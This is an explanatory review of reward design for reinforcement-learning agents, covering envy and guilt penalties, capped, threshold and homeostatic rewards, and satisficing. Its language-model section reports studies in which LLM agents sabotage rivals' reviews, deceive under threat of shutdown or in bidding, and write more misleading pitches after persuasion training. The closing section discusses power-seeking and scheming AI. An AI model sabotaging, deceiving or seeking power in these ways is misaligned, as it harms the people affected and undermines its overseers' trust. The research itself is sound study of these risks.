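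Comparison can sometimes make agents more cooperative. Hughes and colleagues tested their envy and guilt penalties on groups of five agents in two apple-picking games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, so each agent would prefer that others do it. In Harvest (unrelated to the invented harvest example), apples grow back faster where more are left, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the target. Unlike the beam in Gathering, a fine leaves the target in the game.

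Agents with only absolute rewards did badly in these games, but not because they kept attacking one another. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment with Cleanup and a variant of Harvest, in which selfish agents fined each other often at the start of training and then learned to stop. Fining brought a selfish agent no apples and only lowered its reward. The agents still could not reliably avoid overharvesting or keep the water clean.

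In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above that of selfish agents. Envy did not help there, because fining an idle agent does not directly make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could make harvesting sustainable by fining the others when they took too much.

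Both effects depended on the timing of the penalties. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward, but the harm appears much later, so agents have difficulty learning that one causes the other. Envy and guilt penalties arrive while the damage is happening. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

The envious agents in Harvest left enough apples to grow back, but the group lost a huge part of its total reward to fines. The results were strongest with an envy weight of 5, ten times the level above which envy sustains mutual sabotage in the invented harvest example. Hughes and colleagues also placed two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Pressing it gained the poorer agent nothing, and selfish agents left it alone, but envious agents pressed it.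 The same penalty that curbs overharvesting can therefore make an agent destroy what another has. Guilt did not cause these losses, but it worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

McKee and colleagues used a more general kind of comparison. Each of their agents had a preferred division of reward between itself and the others, which they expressed as an angle. An agent at 0° cares about its own reward, one at 45° wants equal shares, and one at 90° wants the reward to go to others. The agent's reward is

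own reward − w × |preferred angle − observed angle|

where w sets the strength of the preference. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time for each episode. Some populations were uniform, while others mixed agents with different angles. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

| Population | Total reward, Harvest variant | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Harvest variant | Equality, Cleanup |
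|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

A preference for equal shares did little to increase the total reward. The angle depends only on proportions, so an equal split satisfies the preference just as well when there is almost nothing to divide. Uniformly altruistic populations earned far more, but a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest served them. Mixed populations with a high average angle shared the reward much more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned the most.

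These results do not cover agents with a competitive preference for a large gap between their own reward and others'. The angle can represent this preference, but McKee and colleagues tested only angles from 0° to 90°.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents with random social preferences and then tested them with purely selfish rewards. In each training episode, agents shared random amounts of one another's rewards and received only noisy information about who shared with whom, so each agent had to infer from the others' behaviour whether they were friendly. When tested in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents cooperated with one another and defected more against an opponent that always defected, while agents trained only on selfish rewards always defected.

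The same training led two agents to exclude a third when food was scarce. In a simulated survival game, three agents could attack each other, and there was food for only two. Selfishly trained agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with random preferences died less and earned more on average. But in some versions, up to 90% of the deaths fell on one agent, because the other two formed a coalition and kept it from the food.

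Baker used only positive sharing in the main experiments. In a closing remark, Baker reports that agents learned to track one another's reputations much more reliably when negative shares, which are relative-performance terms, were allowed. Baker gives no figures for this, but it suggests a limited use for relative terms, because agents may need to meet hostile partners in training to learn to recognise them.

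### Language models in competition

Language models can compete without further training, because a prompt can describe a rival to them. Recent experiments therefore test both how models behave in a competition and what they learn when their training depends on winning.

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) offered eight models a choice between ways of dividing points with another model. In one version, the chooser's best option gave it 5 points and its peer 7, and its second-best option gave it 4 and its peer 2. The second option gives the chooser 1 point less and the peer 5 less, so it yields a higher reward under the averaging formula if β is above one fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second option at every turn and defended it as good for both sides. In another version, Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that heavily penalised its peer even when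 it lost points itself, while Grok 3 mini mostly sought points for itself.

The choices are hard to interpret. Mistral Small 3.2 also reliably chose the option with 4 and 2 points. Ramamoorthy and colleagues classify the model as cooperative because its responses mentioned fairness, but they interpret the same choice by Claude as a way of staying ahead. A player who dislikes being behind would also choose this option. The prompts also stated whether the model was leading or trailing, which may have suggested that the gap mattered. Some models gave up points to lower a peer's total, but the results don't show that they had a stable preference for doing so.

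A larger experiment gave models a material reason for sabotage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated a scientific conference in which 50 language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed their competitors' papers. The conference accepted the top 27%, so an agent could improve its chances by giving a rival's paper an unfairly low score. The expected benefit was small because the freed place could go to any rejected paper. A dishonest review also carried a 1% risk of an audit, followed by a two-round ban.

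Most agents acting alone did not sabotage others most of the time. Under a fixed limit on submissions, agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged in 12% of their opportunities and those based on Qwen3.7-Flash in 13%. Li and colleagues also placed some agents in rings of five, whose members tried to maximise the ring's acceptances. Sabotaging an outsider is worth five times as much to such a ring as to a lone agent, if its members have equally many papers waiting for a place. Ring members sabotaged outsiders in 75% of their opportunities with DeepSeek and 30% with Qwen.

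Li and colleagues then told ring members to count only their own papers, which removed the extra incentive. Sabotage fell, but DeepSeek members still did it in 39% of cases, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings. For Qwen, the rates were 26% and 15%. A simple calculating agent with the same selfish goal showed no such difference between members and outsiders. Belonging to a group therefore made the models more hostile to outsiders than their stated goal could explain. This is the strongest evidence here that a language model's competitive behaviour can depart from its incentives. However, the rules listed sabotage as an option, and agents might do it less if they had to think of it themselves.

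Describing a game as something to win or lose can have little effect on how often models deceive. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models never deceived in the neutral version of a game. Defining a loss raised the deception rate to only 1.28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32% for Qwen 3 235B, whereas a threat of shutdown triggered substantial deception in some models. Bidding against other agents for a task gives more room for exaggeration. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had deception rates above 84% without encouragement. Explicit permission to deceive increased the density of deception in GPT-5's bids, but it did not win more often.

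Training a model to win can change its behavior even if nobody asks it to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version most readers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

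The trained models won up to 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%. The exception was Llama's social media posts under the second method, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% although the posts became more popular. Most of the absolute changes were small. The gains in persuasiveness with simulated readers also appeared with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

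This training rewarded one version for beating another, but neither could sabotage its competitor, and the harm fell on readers. A model rewarded for its total sales, without comparison to a rival, would have the same reason to mislead customers and could learn the same exaggerations. El and Zou's results are therefore better evidence about rewarding persuasion than about rivalry.

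## Rewards that flatten at a target

A designer who counts 10 units as enough needs a reward that rises up to 10 units and then stops rising. Several curves do this at least roughly, and the choice between them affects whether agents have a reason to harm one another, what they must remember and which risks they take. In the formulas below, x is the agent's result and T is the target. The slope is the extra reward per extra unit of x.

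| Shape | Reward for result x | Slope below the target | Slope above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | min(x, T) | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth curve | 1 − exp(−x/τ) | positive, shrinking | positive, close to 0 |
| Threshold | 1 if x is at least T, otherwise 0 | 0, then a jump at T | 0 |
| Peaked reward | minus the distance from x to T | 1 | −1 |
| Homeostatic band | 0 inside the band, minus the distance to it outside | 1 | 0 inside the band, −1 beyond it |

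The hard cap and the threshold are plateau rewards, exactly flat above the target. The threshold is also flat below it, so an agent with 9 units earns the same as an agent with none. The smooth curve never becomes completely flat. Its slope is exp(−x/τ)/τ, where the constant τ (tau) sets how fast the curve levels off. With τ = 4, an agent earns 78% of the maximum at 6 units, 92% at 10 and 95% at 12.

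A shrinking slope still gives the agent a reason to gather more. If outcomes are deterministic and the agent has no other objective, the smooth curve ranks them in the same order as x itself, so it doesn't change the best policy. Vamplew and colleagues make this point about agents with a single objective. They suggest a reward that falls once x passes the target T, such as −|T − x|, and mention tasks in which gathering more than the agent needs would harm others.

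*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) uses a squared penalty for objectives such as keeping a temperature near its ideal value. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones with the same total. An agent with two such objectives loses 4 if it misses one by 2 units, but 2 if it misses each by 1. Under −|T − x| it would lose 2 either way.

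### Why a logarithm never saturates

The logarithm ln(x + 1) looks similar on a graph because it has diminishing returns, with a slope of 1/(x + 1), but it has no upper limit. Doubling a large stock adds about 0.69, whether the stock is a thousand units or a billion. Smith and colleagues chose a logarithm for gains because it is unbounded. They note that with 1 − exp(−x), increases beyond x = 1 would carry very little weight.

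The difference matters when an agent can gamble. Suppose an agent has 10 units and can stake them all on a coin flip. With the logarithm, it accepts if winning would leave it with more than 120 units, since half of ln(121) equals ln(11). With the smooth curve and τ = 4, it refuses however large the prize is, because it already has 92% of the maximum reward and the flip has an expected reward of at most 50% of the maximum.

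### The harvest with a cap

Suppose each agent in the harvest example needs 10 units and receives the reward min(x, 10), where x is its own harvest. If A sabotages B and drops from 12 units to 11 in the process, A's reward stays at 10. Under a score-difference reward, the same act would have earned A +2. The cap therefore removes the motive to harm B, but it doesn't deter harm, because A's reward doesn't depend on B's harvest. Harvesting another unit doesn't change A's reward either, so the reward doesn't determine whether A stops harvesting.

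A capped absolute reward can be better or worse than an uncapped one, depending on whether sabotage is profitable. In the variant where the saboteur picks up most of what its victim loses, the cap helps by removing that gain. In the original example, the saboteur loses 1 unit through sabotage, and the cap makes things worse because that loss no longer deters it.

The shapes give an agent with 12 units the following incentives, with the band running from 10 to 12:

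| Reward | Change from sabotage (12 to 11 units) | Change from harvesting one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reward without a cap | −1 | +1 |
| Logarithm | −0.080 | +0.074 |
| Smooth curve, τ = 4 | −0.014 | +0.011 |
| Hard cap or threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Homeostatic band | 0 | −1 |
| Peaked reward | +1 | −1 |

The peaked reward discourages overharvesting but brings back a motive for sabotage. Agent A has 2 units too many and can get rid of one through sabotage. A designer who uses this reward should therefore give agents a harmless way to dispose of a surplus, such as leaving it in the field or giving it to an agent that is below its target.

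### A cap on each step or on the whole episode

So far the cap has applied to the result of a whole episode. Learning algorithms work with rewards at each time step, and capping those has a different effect. Suppose an agent can harvest 1 unit per step for 50 steps. If the designer caps each step's reward at 10, or even at 1, the agent still earns 50 because no step's reward exceeds the cap. If the designer instead caps the whole return at 10, the agent earns min(50, 10) = 10, and the last 40 units add nothing.

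Caps on single-step rewards have been common for reasons unrelated to moderation. DQN, which learned to play many Atari games, limited every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that such an agent maximises how often it gets rewards rather than their sum, which sometimes leads to qualitatively different behaviour. A cap on each step can thus make an agent favour collecting many small rewards.

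### What the agent has to remember

A cap on the whole return creates a difficulty for the learning algorithm. Many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state s by looking one step ahead:

V(s) = the highest expected value of r + γV(s′) over all actions

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The equation leaves out what the agent has already collected. This is harmless for a plain sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. With a cap, past and future no longer add up. An agent with 6 units that will harvest 7 more ends with min(13, 10) = 10, but capping the two parts separately and adding them gives 6 + 7 = 13. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general rule that non-linear curves invalidate the Bellman equation for this reason.

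When the reward is capped at a target, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already collected. Suppose the cap is 10 units, and on its last move the agent can either take 1 unit for certain or try for 4 units with a 40% chance of success. If it already has 9 units, the safe choice gives a reward of 10, while the gamble gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. If it has 6 units, the safe choice gives 7 and the gamble gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. The agent should therefore play safe with 9 units and gamble with 6, even if its position and options are otherwise the same.

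The usual remedy is to make the running total c part of the state. Without discounting, the recursion becomes

V(s, c) = the highest expected value of V(s′, c + r) over all actions

and an episode that ends with total c has the value min(c, T). The larger state makes learning more demanding. In a field with 100 locations, an agent that never loses units has to distinguish 11 totals (0 to 9, and 10 or more), which makes 1,100 states instead of 100. If it can lose units, it also has to know how large its surplus is.

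The smooth exponential curve is an exception because the agent can choose well without knowing its running total. Since exp(−(past + future)/τ) equals exp(−past/τ) × exp(−future/τ), the past only rescales the part that the agent can still influence, and the best option stays the same. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, describe an earlier proof that only straight lines and exponential curves work without the running total in undiscounted episodes of limited length. This is a drawback for a designer who wants a target, because the agent has a fixed dislike of risk and no level at which its behaviour changes. Offered the same safe and risky harvests, it chooses the same way whether it holds 2 units or 20.

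*R2L* (2025) maximises the probability of reaching a given return by including in the state how much return is still needed. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) supplies the running total to both the network that chooses actions and the one that evaluates them. It also includes the limits in the starting state, so one can test a policy under different limits without retraining it.

After training, an ordinary agent can do without rewards because its policy depends only on what it observes, but an agent with a target for the whole episode must keep measuring its total reward. Vamplew and Foale (2026) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that measuring this total is easy in a video game but harder for a robot deployed without the motion-capture sensors its developers used to compute its rewards.

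A learned model could estimate the missing rewards, but an agent that relies on estimates may need a different policy. In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent collects two goods, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. It receives 4 units of one good at random and then picks 4 units of either. An agent that knows which good it received picks the other and always scores 4. An agent that knows only the average picks the wrong good half the time and so averages 2. It would do better on another route that always yields 3 units of each good, for a score of 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training an agent on estimated rewards from the start if it will have to rely on them later.

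### Enough on average or enough every time

When results vary from episode to episode, a designer must also decide whether to average before or after applying the curve. Let u be the utility function, which converts a return G into its worth to the designer, and let E stand for the expected value. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two objectives:

- the **utility of the expected return**, u(E[G]), which averages over episodes first and then applies the curve
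- the **expected utility of the return**, E[u(G)], which applies the curve to each episode and then averages

Expected utility and the utility of the expected return are equal if the utility function u is a straight line. They can differ greatly if u equals the return up to a cap of 10. If a policy yields 0 units in half of all episodes and 20 in the other half, its expected return is 10, so the utility of its expected return is 10, the highest possible. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, because a surplus in one episode does not make up for a shortage in another. Expected utility is the right objective if an agent has to get through each winter on that year's harvest. The utility of the expected return suits a designer who cares only about the average return over many episodes.

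*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares these objectives with ones that apply a curve at each step. In its example, an agent assigns three workers to three tasks every day for a month, and the work exposes them to a toxic substance. Each worker's dose depends on the task and the worker's skill. Harm follows an S-shaped curve centred on a dose of 25 per day or 400 per month.

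When the curve applied to each day's dose, the agent mostly kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skills. If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the average dose is about 17.5 a day, which is well below the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. When the curve applied to each month's total, the agent rotated the workers and kept all three close to the monthly limit, sometimes exceeding the daily one. When it applied to the average over many months, the agent protected the two more skilled workers and gave the least skilled one much of the worst work. When Mertens and colleagues combined all three objectives, the agent exposed the least skilled worker even more.

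These results come from three training runs per objective, each objective with its own learning algorithm, so some of the differences may be due to the algorithms. Still, one would expect an S-shaped curve to lead to the sacrifice of one worker, because further exposure adds almost no measured harm once a worker is far above the limit.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Dynamic programming finds a best policy by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, usually storing one number per state, the expected return. Distributional dynamic programming stores the probability of each possible return. Ávila Pires and colleagues combine this with a running total, which they call stock, and prove that the method can maximise any expected utility in undiscounted episodes of limited length.

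The starting stock can also set the target. If every apple adds 1 and the reward is the negative of the final stock's distance from 0, an agent that starts at −3 does best by collecting exactly three apples, and one that starts at −2 does best by collecting two. A single agent can therefore learn to meet many targets, whereas a separate reward function for each number of apples might require training a separate agent for each one.

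Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that an ordinary algorithm can maximise many expected utilities if its state includes the stock. Without discounting, the designer sets the reward at each step to f(new stock) − f(old stock), where f is the chosen curve. With a hard cap at 10, going from 9 units to 10 gives a reward of 1, going from 10 to 11 gives 0, and falling from 10 to 9 gives −1. Using the full distribution also makes it possible to pursue goals that are not averages, such as a rule that treats every policy with any chance of a shortfall as equally unacceptable. This rule cannot be converted into ordinary rewards in this way.

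### Homeostatic rewards

The same kind of reward appeared earlier in a theory of animal behaviour. Animals keep internal states such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and an ideal state, the set point. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so food is rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to a full one.

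Let D₀ be the drive at the start of an episode, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Over n steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ.

Every drive except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum reduces to the first drive minus the last. The last drive is a distance and can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀. An agent that starts with 0 units and has a set point of 10 can earn at most 10. If it ends with 12 units, it is 2 past the set point and earns 10 − 2 = 8. Moving away from the set point and coming back earns nothing extra, because the loss on the way out cancels the gain on the return.

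The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping harmless, but here it also has a drawback. Without discounting, two policies that end at the same level earn the same total, even if one of them nearly starves the agent on the way. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting solves this problem. In an endless episode, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The total still cannot exceed the starting drive, and the agent now loses reward for every step it spends away from the set point.

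Keramati and Gutkin's drive penalizes excess and shortage alike. Ávila Pires and colleagues object that a sated agent would not actively make itself hungry again, and they propose a version that penalizes only shortages. When the agent has a single need, this version puts a hard cap on reward, so the agent gains nothing more by exceeding the target.

### A need that returns

An agent with a one-off target, such as collecting 10 units to build a shelter, has no use for more units once it reaches the target. But hunger returns because the body keeps using energy. If an agent's store shrinks by 1 unit per step, it must eat 100 units to stay at its set point for 100 steps, even though its reward over that time is 0. The telescoping argument limits the agent's reward but not its consumption, which affects the other agents in a shared field.

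Total reward is also limited only if the agent loses reward every time its drive rises. If a designer rewards eating but subtracts nothing when the store runs down, the agent receives a reward of 3 each time it loses 3 units and replaces them. The total then has no upper limit, and the agent may gain reward by wasting food so that it can eat again.

An agent that currently has enough can still act to meet a need that will return. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that saw a signal one hour before an injection of alcohol lowered its body temperature. It learned to start warming itself at the signal, before its temperature fell, as animals had done in an earlier experiment. By the same logic, a full agent that expects to be hungry later has a reason to secure food, and in a shared environment this may mean keeping others away from it. The set point does not limit how much food the agent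 guards, because it applies only to what the agent has eaten.

### Reaching the target sooner

Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, even when the reward has an upper limit. With γ = 0.9, a homeostatic agent that is 10 units short gets a discounted reward of 10 if it fills the gap in the first step, but only 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, if it fills the gap in the fifth. An agent may therefore still have a reason to push another aside to get to the food first, even if there is enough for both.

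A designer also has to decide whether the target applies to the discounted or the undiscounted total. Suppose an agent harvests 1 unit per step and the designer caps the discounted total at 10, with γ = 0.9. The discounted total is about 9.95 after 50 steps and never reaches its limit of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent therefore always has a reason to harvest another unit, even though the designer considered 10 units enough. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* uses an undiscounted running total but leaves open whether there is a principled reason to do so. Avoiding this extra harvesting is one such reason when the target stands for a fixed number of units.

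Applying a threshold to a discounted total can have the opposite effect. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. If any positive discounted total counts as full success, waiting one more step never lowers the agent's score, however often it has already waited. A method that looks one step ahead may therefore postpone the reward forever. Their guarantees for endless, discounted tasks cover the hard cap and the peaked reward but not the threshold, because it is discontinuous. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach to other forms of discounting.

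### Gambling below a threshold

The jump in a threshold reward also affects how agents deal with risk. Suppose an agent has 6 units, a target of 10 and one move left. It can take 2 units for certain, or take a gamble with a 30% chance of gaining 4 and a 70% chance of gaining nothing. The gamble adds only 1.2 units on average, but it is the only option that can reach the target.

| Reward | Expected reward, 2 units for certain | Expected reward, 30% chance of 4 units |
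|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hard cap at 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Smooth curve, τ = 4 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| Peaked reward at 10 | −2 | −2.8 |

Only the threshold favours the gamble. Ending with 8 units is worth no more than ending with 6, so any chance of reaching 10 is better than none. The agent would accept a 1% chance of success even if failure meant losing all 6 of its units. In a shared environment, the gamble might be a fight over another agent's store. An agent with the hard cap would choose a fight for 4 units over 2 safe units only if its chance of winning was above one half, even if it lost no units in defeat.

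The cap also makes large prizes less tempting. If the gamble offered a 30% chance of winning 10 units, an agent with an uncapped reward would accept, since it would end with 9 units on average instead of 8. With the cap, units above 10 add no reward, so the gamble still yields only 7.2 on average.

The same pattern appears in finance. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) considers investors who want to maximise the probability of reaching a fixed level of wealth that safe investments alone could not provide. Their best strategy is "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". A threshold leads to gambling when safe choices cannot reach the target, for instance because the deadline is close or the designer has set the target too high. If the harvesting agent had two moves left and could take 2 safe units each time, it would reach 10 with certainty and have no reason to gamble.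 A reward for coming first has a similar effect, with the best rival's score as the threshold.

Starvation is a natural threshold, and biologists have looked for the same behaviour in animals. In an early experiment described in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. They preferred the constant feeder when they had plenty of energy and the varying one when they were short of it. The evidence since then is mixed, according to *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*. The rats in that study avoided risky food patches when travel between patches was short, but were merely indifferent to the risk when travel was long and food was harder to get. A later version of the theory predicts indifference at both extremes,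 which also fits a threshold, because a gamble makes no difference to an animal that is certain to survive or to one that would starve even if it won.

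## Why a flat reward does not by itself make an agent stop

A designer who caps an agent's reward at 10 units usually wants the agent to stop harvesting at about 10 units. The cap does not ensure this, because it changes only what the agent earns. How the agent chooses and what it ends up doing are separate matters:

- A **saturating reward** describes what the agent earns.
- **Satisficing** describes how the agent chooses.
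- **Stopping** describes what the agent does. Once it has enough, it takes no more.

Each can occur without the others. Simon's house owner, who accepts any offer of $15,000 or more, satisfices even if a higher price would be worth more. An agent with an uncapped reward stops if harvesting more would lower its total reward. A satisficing agent can end up with far more than it needs if the first acceptable plan it finds yields 50 units. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, notes that even a maximiser would count as a satisficer under Simon's definition.

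An agent may carry on after its reward saturates because it is indifferent between stopping and continuing, because it may be uncertain whether it has reached the target, and because resources are useful for almost any goal.

### Indifference above the target

An agent above its target gets the same capped reward whether it harvests, rests or tramples the field, so a trained agent may keep harvesting out of habit. Training strengthens this habit while the agent is below the target, because harvesting then raises its reward, and no difference in reward weakens the habit once the agent is above the target.

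Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two experiments in which agents kept habits from training in new environments. One agent had learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another, trained where trees were plentiful, had learned to chop as fast as possible, and it deforested other environments. Neither experiment tested a plateau reward, but the first agent kept collecting keys even though it was missing out on chests. On a plateau, an agent would not even lose reward by continuing.

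A small penalty is enough to break the tie between harvesting and resting. If each harvested unit reduces reward by 0.001, an agent with 12 units does better to rest. Physical robots face such a penalty because movement uses energy and wears out parts. In a simulation, the designer usually has to add one. Even without a penalty, an indifferent agent could just as well learn to rest as to keep harvesting.

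A smooth curve has no ties, but as Vamplew and colleagues pointed out, its shrinking slope still rewards the agent for getting more. They add that a shrinking slope can work for an agent with several objectives, because once it has plenty of one good, it gains more reward by turning to another. For an agent with a single objective, a penalty can take the place of the second objective. With the curve 1 − exp(−x/4) and a penalty of 0.02 per unit, the tenth unit adds 0.023 before the penalty and the eleventh adds 0.018, so the agent stops at 10. With half that penalty it stops at 13, so the stopping point depends on the penalty as well as the curve.

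### Uncertainty and overshoot

An agent that can't predict its harvest exactly has a reason to aim above the target. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 if it ends with at least 10 units and 0 otherwise, and its actual harvest is normally distributed around the planned amount with a standard deviation of 2.

| Planned harvest | Probability of reaching 10 | Gain from the last two units | Expected reward with a hard cap at 10 |
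|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | | 9.20 |
| 12 | 0.841 | 0.341 | 9.83 |
| 14 | 0.977 | 0.136 | 9.98 |
| 16 | 0.999 | 0.021 | 9.999 |

If harvesting carries no penalty, a plan for 16 units beats a plan for 14, a plan for 18 beats a plan for 16, and so on. The same is true under the hard cap, as the last column shows. But the gains shrink quickly. If every two extra units reduce the reward by 0.03, going from 12 to 14 is worthwhile but going from 14 to 16 is not, so the agent stops at 14, 4 units above the target.

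Some overshoot is sensible, because an agent that needs 10 units to survive the winter and plans for exactly 10 would fall short half the time. Better forecasts reduce the overshoot needed. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 unit, a plan for 12 units succeeds with probability 0.977.

In a shared field, however, the agents' safety margins add up. If 100 agents each need 10 units, a field that yields 1,200 has enough for all of them. If each aims for 14 units to be safe, they need 1,400. A common reserve would be smaller if the agents can share and their harvests vary independently. The standard deviation of their total harvest is then only 20, so 40 extra units make the total sufficient with probability 0.977, whereas separate reserves require 400 extra units. A drought that hits every agent would remove this advantage.

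An agent may also be unsure how much it already has. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent with a bounded reward for paperclips that obsessively counts the ones it has made. Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in which an AI system takes over galaxies to get resources for repeatedly checking the count. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, replies that such checks add extremely little value compared with the first paperclip, so they are unlikely to be worthwhile if they interfere with making it. Under the threshold reward, an agent that is 99% sure of having 10 units can gain at most 0.01 from all further checking, so it will not give up more than 0.01 of expected reward to check. If checking does not reduce its expected reward, though, it has no reason to stop.

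### More options help with most goals

Food stores, money and continued operation help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and some infer that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that satisficing agents are in one respect no exception, even though they do not look for the best outcome.

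Their introductory example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser picks the outcome worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

| Utility of the ghost | Number of orders | Maximiser | Satisficer |
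|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | ghost | ghost or fruit, 50% each |
| 5 | 2 | fruit | ghost or fruit, 50% each |
| 0 | 2 | fruit | fruit |

The maximiser chooses fruit in four of the six orders. The satisficer is more likely to choose fruit in two orders and equally likely to choose fruit or the ghost in the other four. It favours fruit overall because there are two kinds of fruit and only one ghost.

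Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem applies when a set of outcomes B contains n copies of a smaller set A. Here, "copies" means that swapping outcome labels can map A onto n different parts of B without changing the full set of available outcomes. In Pac-Man, n is 2. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B. The result holds for satisficers with any threshold and for every other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including a rule that picks the worst one.

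The theorem counts reassignments of utilities and does not predict which goals agents will have. A designer who wants 10 units of harvest did not choose that goal at random. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. The count is therefore most informative when nobody knows which goals training has produced.

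Which way the satisficer leans also depends on how it chooses among acceptable outcomes. Suppose Pac-Man goes left if he does nothing, and he does nothing whenever the result is good enough. He then ends up with the ghost in four of the six orders. The theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule depends on which option is the default as well as on the utilities. An agent that stops harvesting once it has enough follows the same kind of rule.

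The satisficer in the theorem picks an outcome at random and then brings it about, which is very different from picking actions at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare a driver who heads for a random destination with one who turns the wheel at random. An agent that acts at random once it is above its target is unlikely to reach outcomes that require a long plan. An agent must also be able to find the larger set of options. DQN, the Atari-playing system, could not learn to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward would have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to appear as learning algorithms improve.

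Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine how much power an agent will seek, and the only power Pac-Man exercises is staying alive. Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent, the agent pursuing it, and the agent pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though money would help with many goals, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. This argument works for agents that care about several things, but an agent rewarded only for its own capped harvest has no such competing concerns, so something else has to make seizing power unattractive.

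Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether an AI system might behave well in training in order to gain power later, considers the downsides of seeking power. If the system only wants to make at least one paperclip and can make a dozen now, a small chance of taking over the world later adds almost nothing. Many people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to found a billion-dollar company, because doing so is costly and usually fails.

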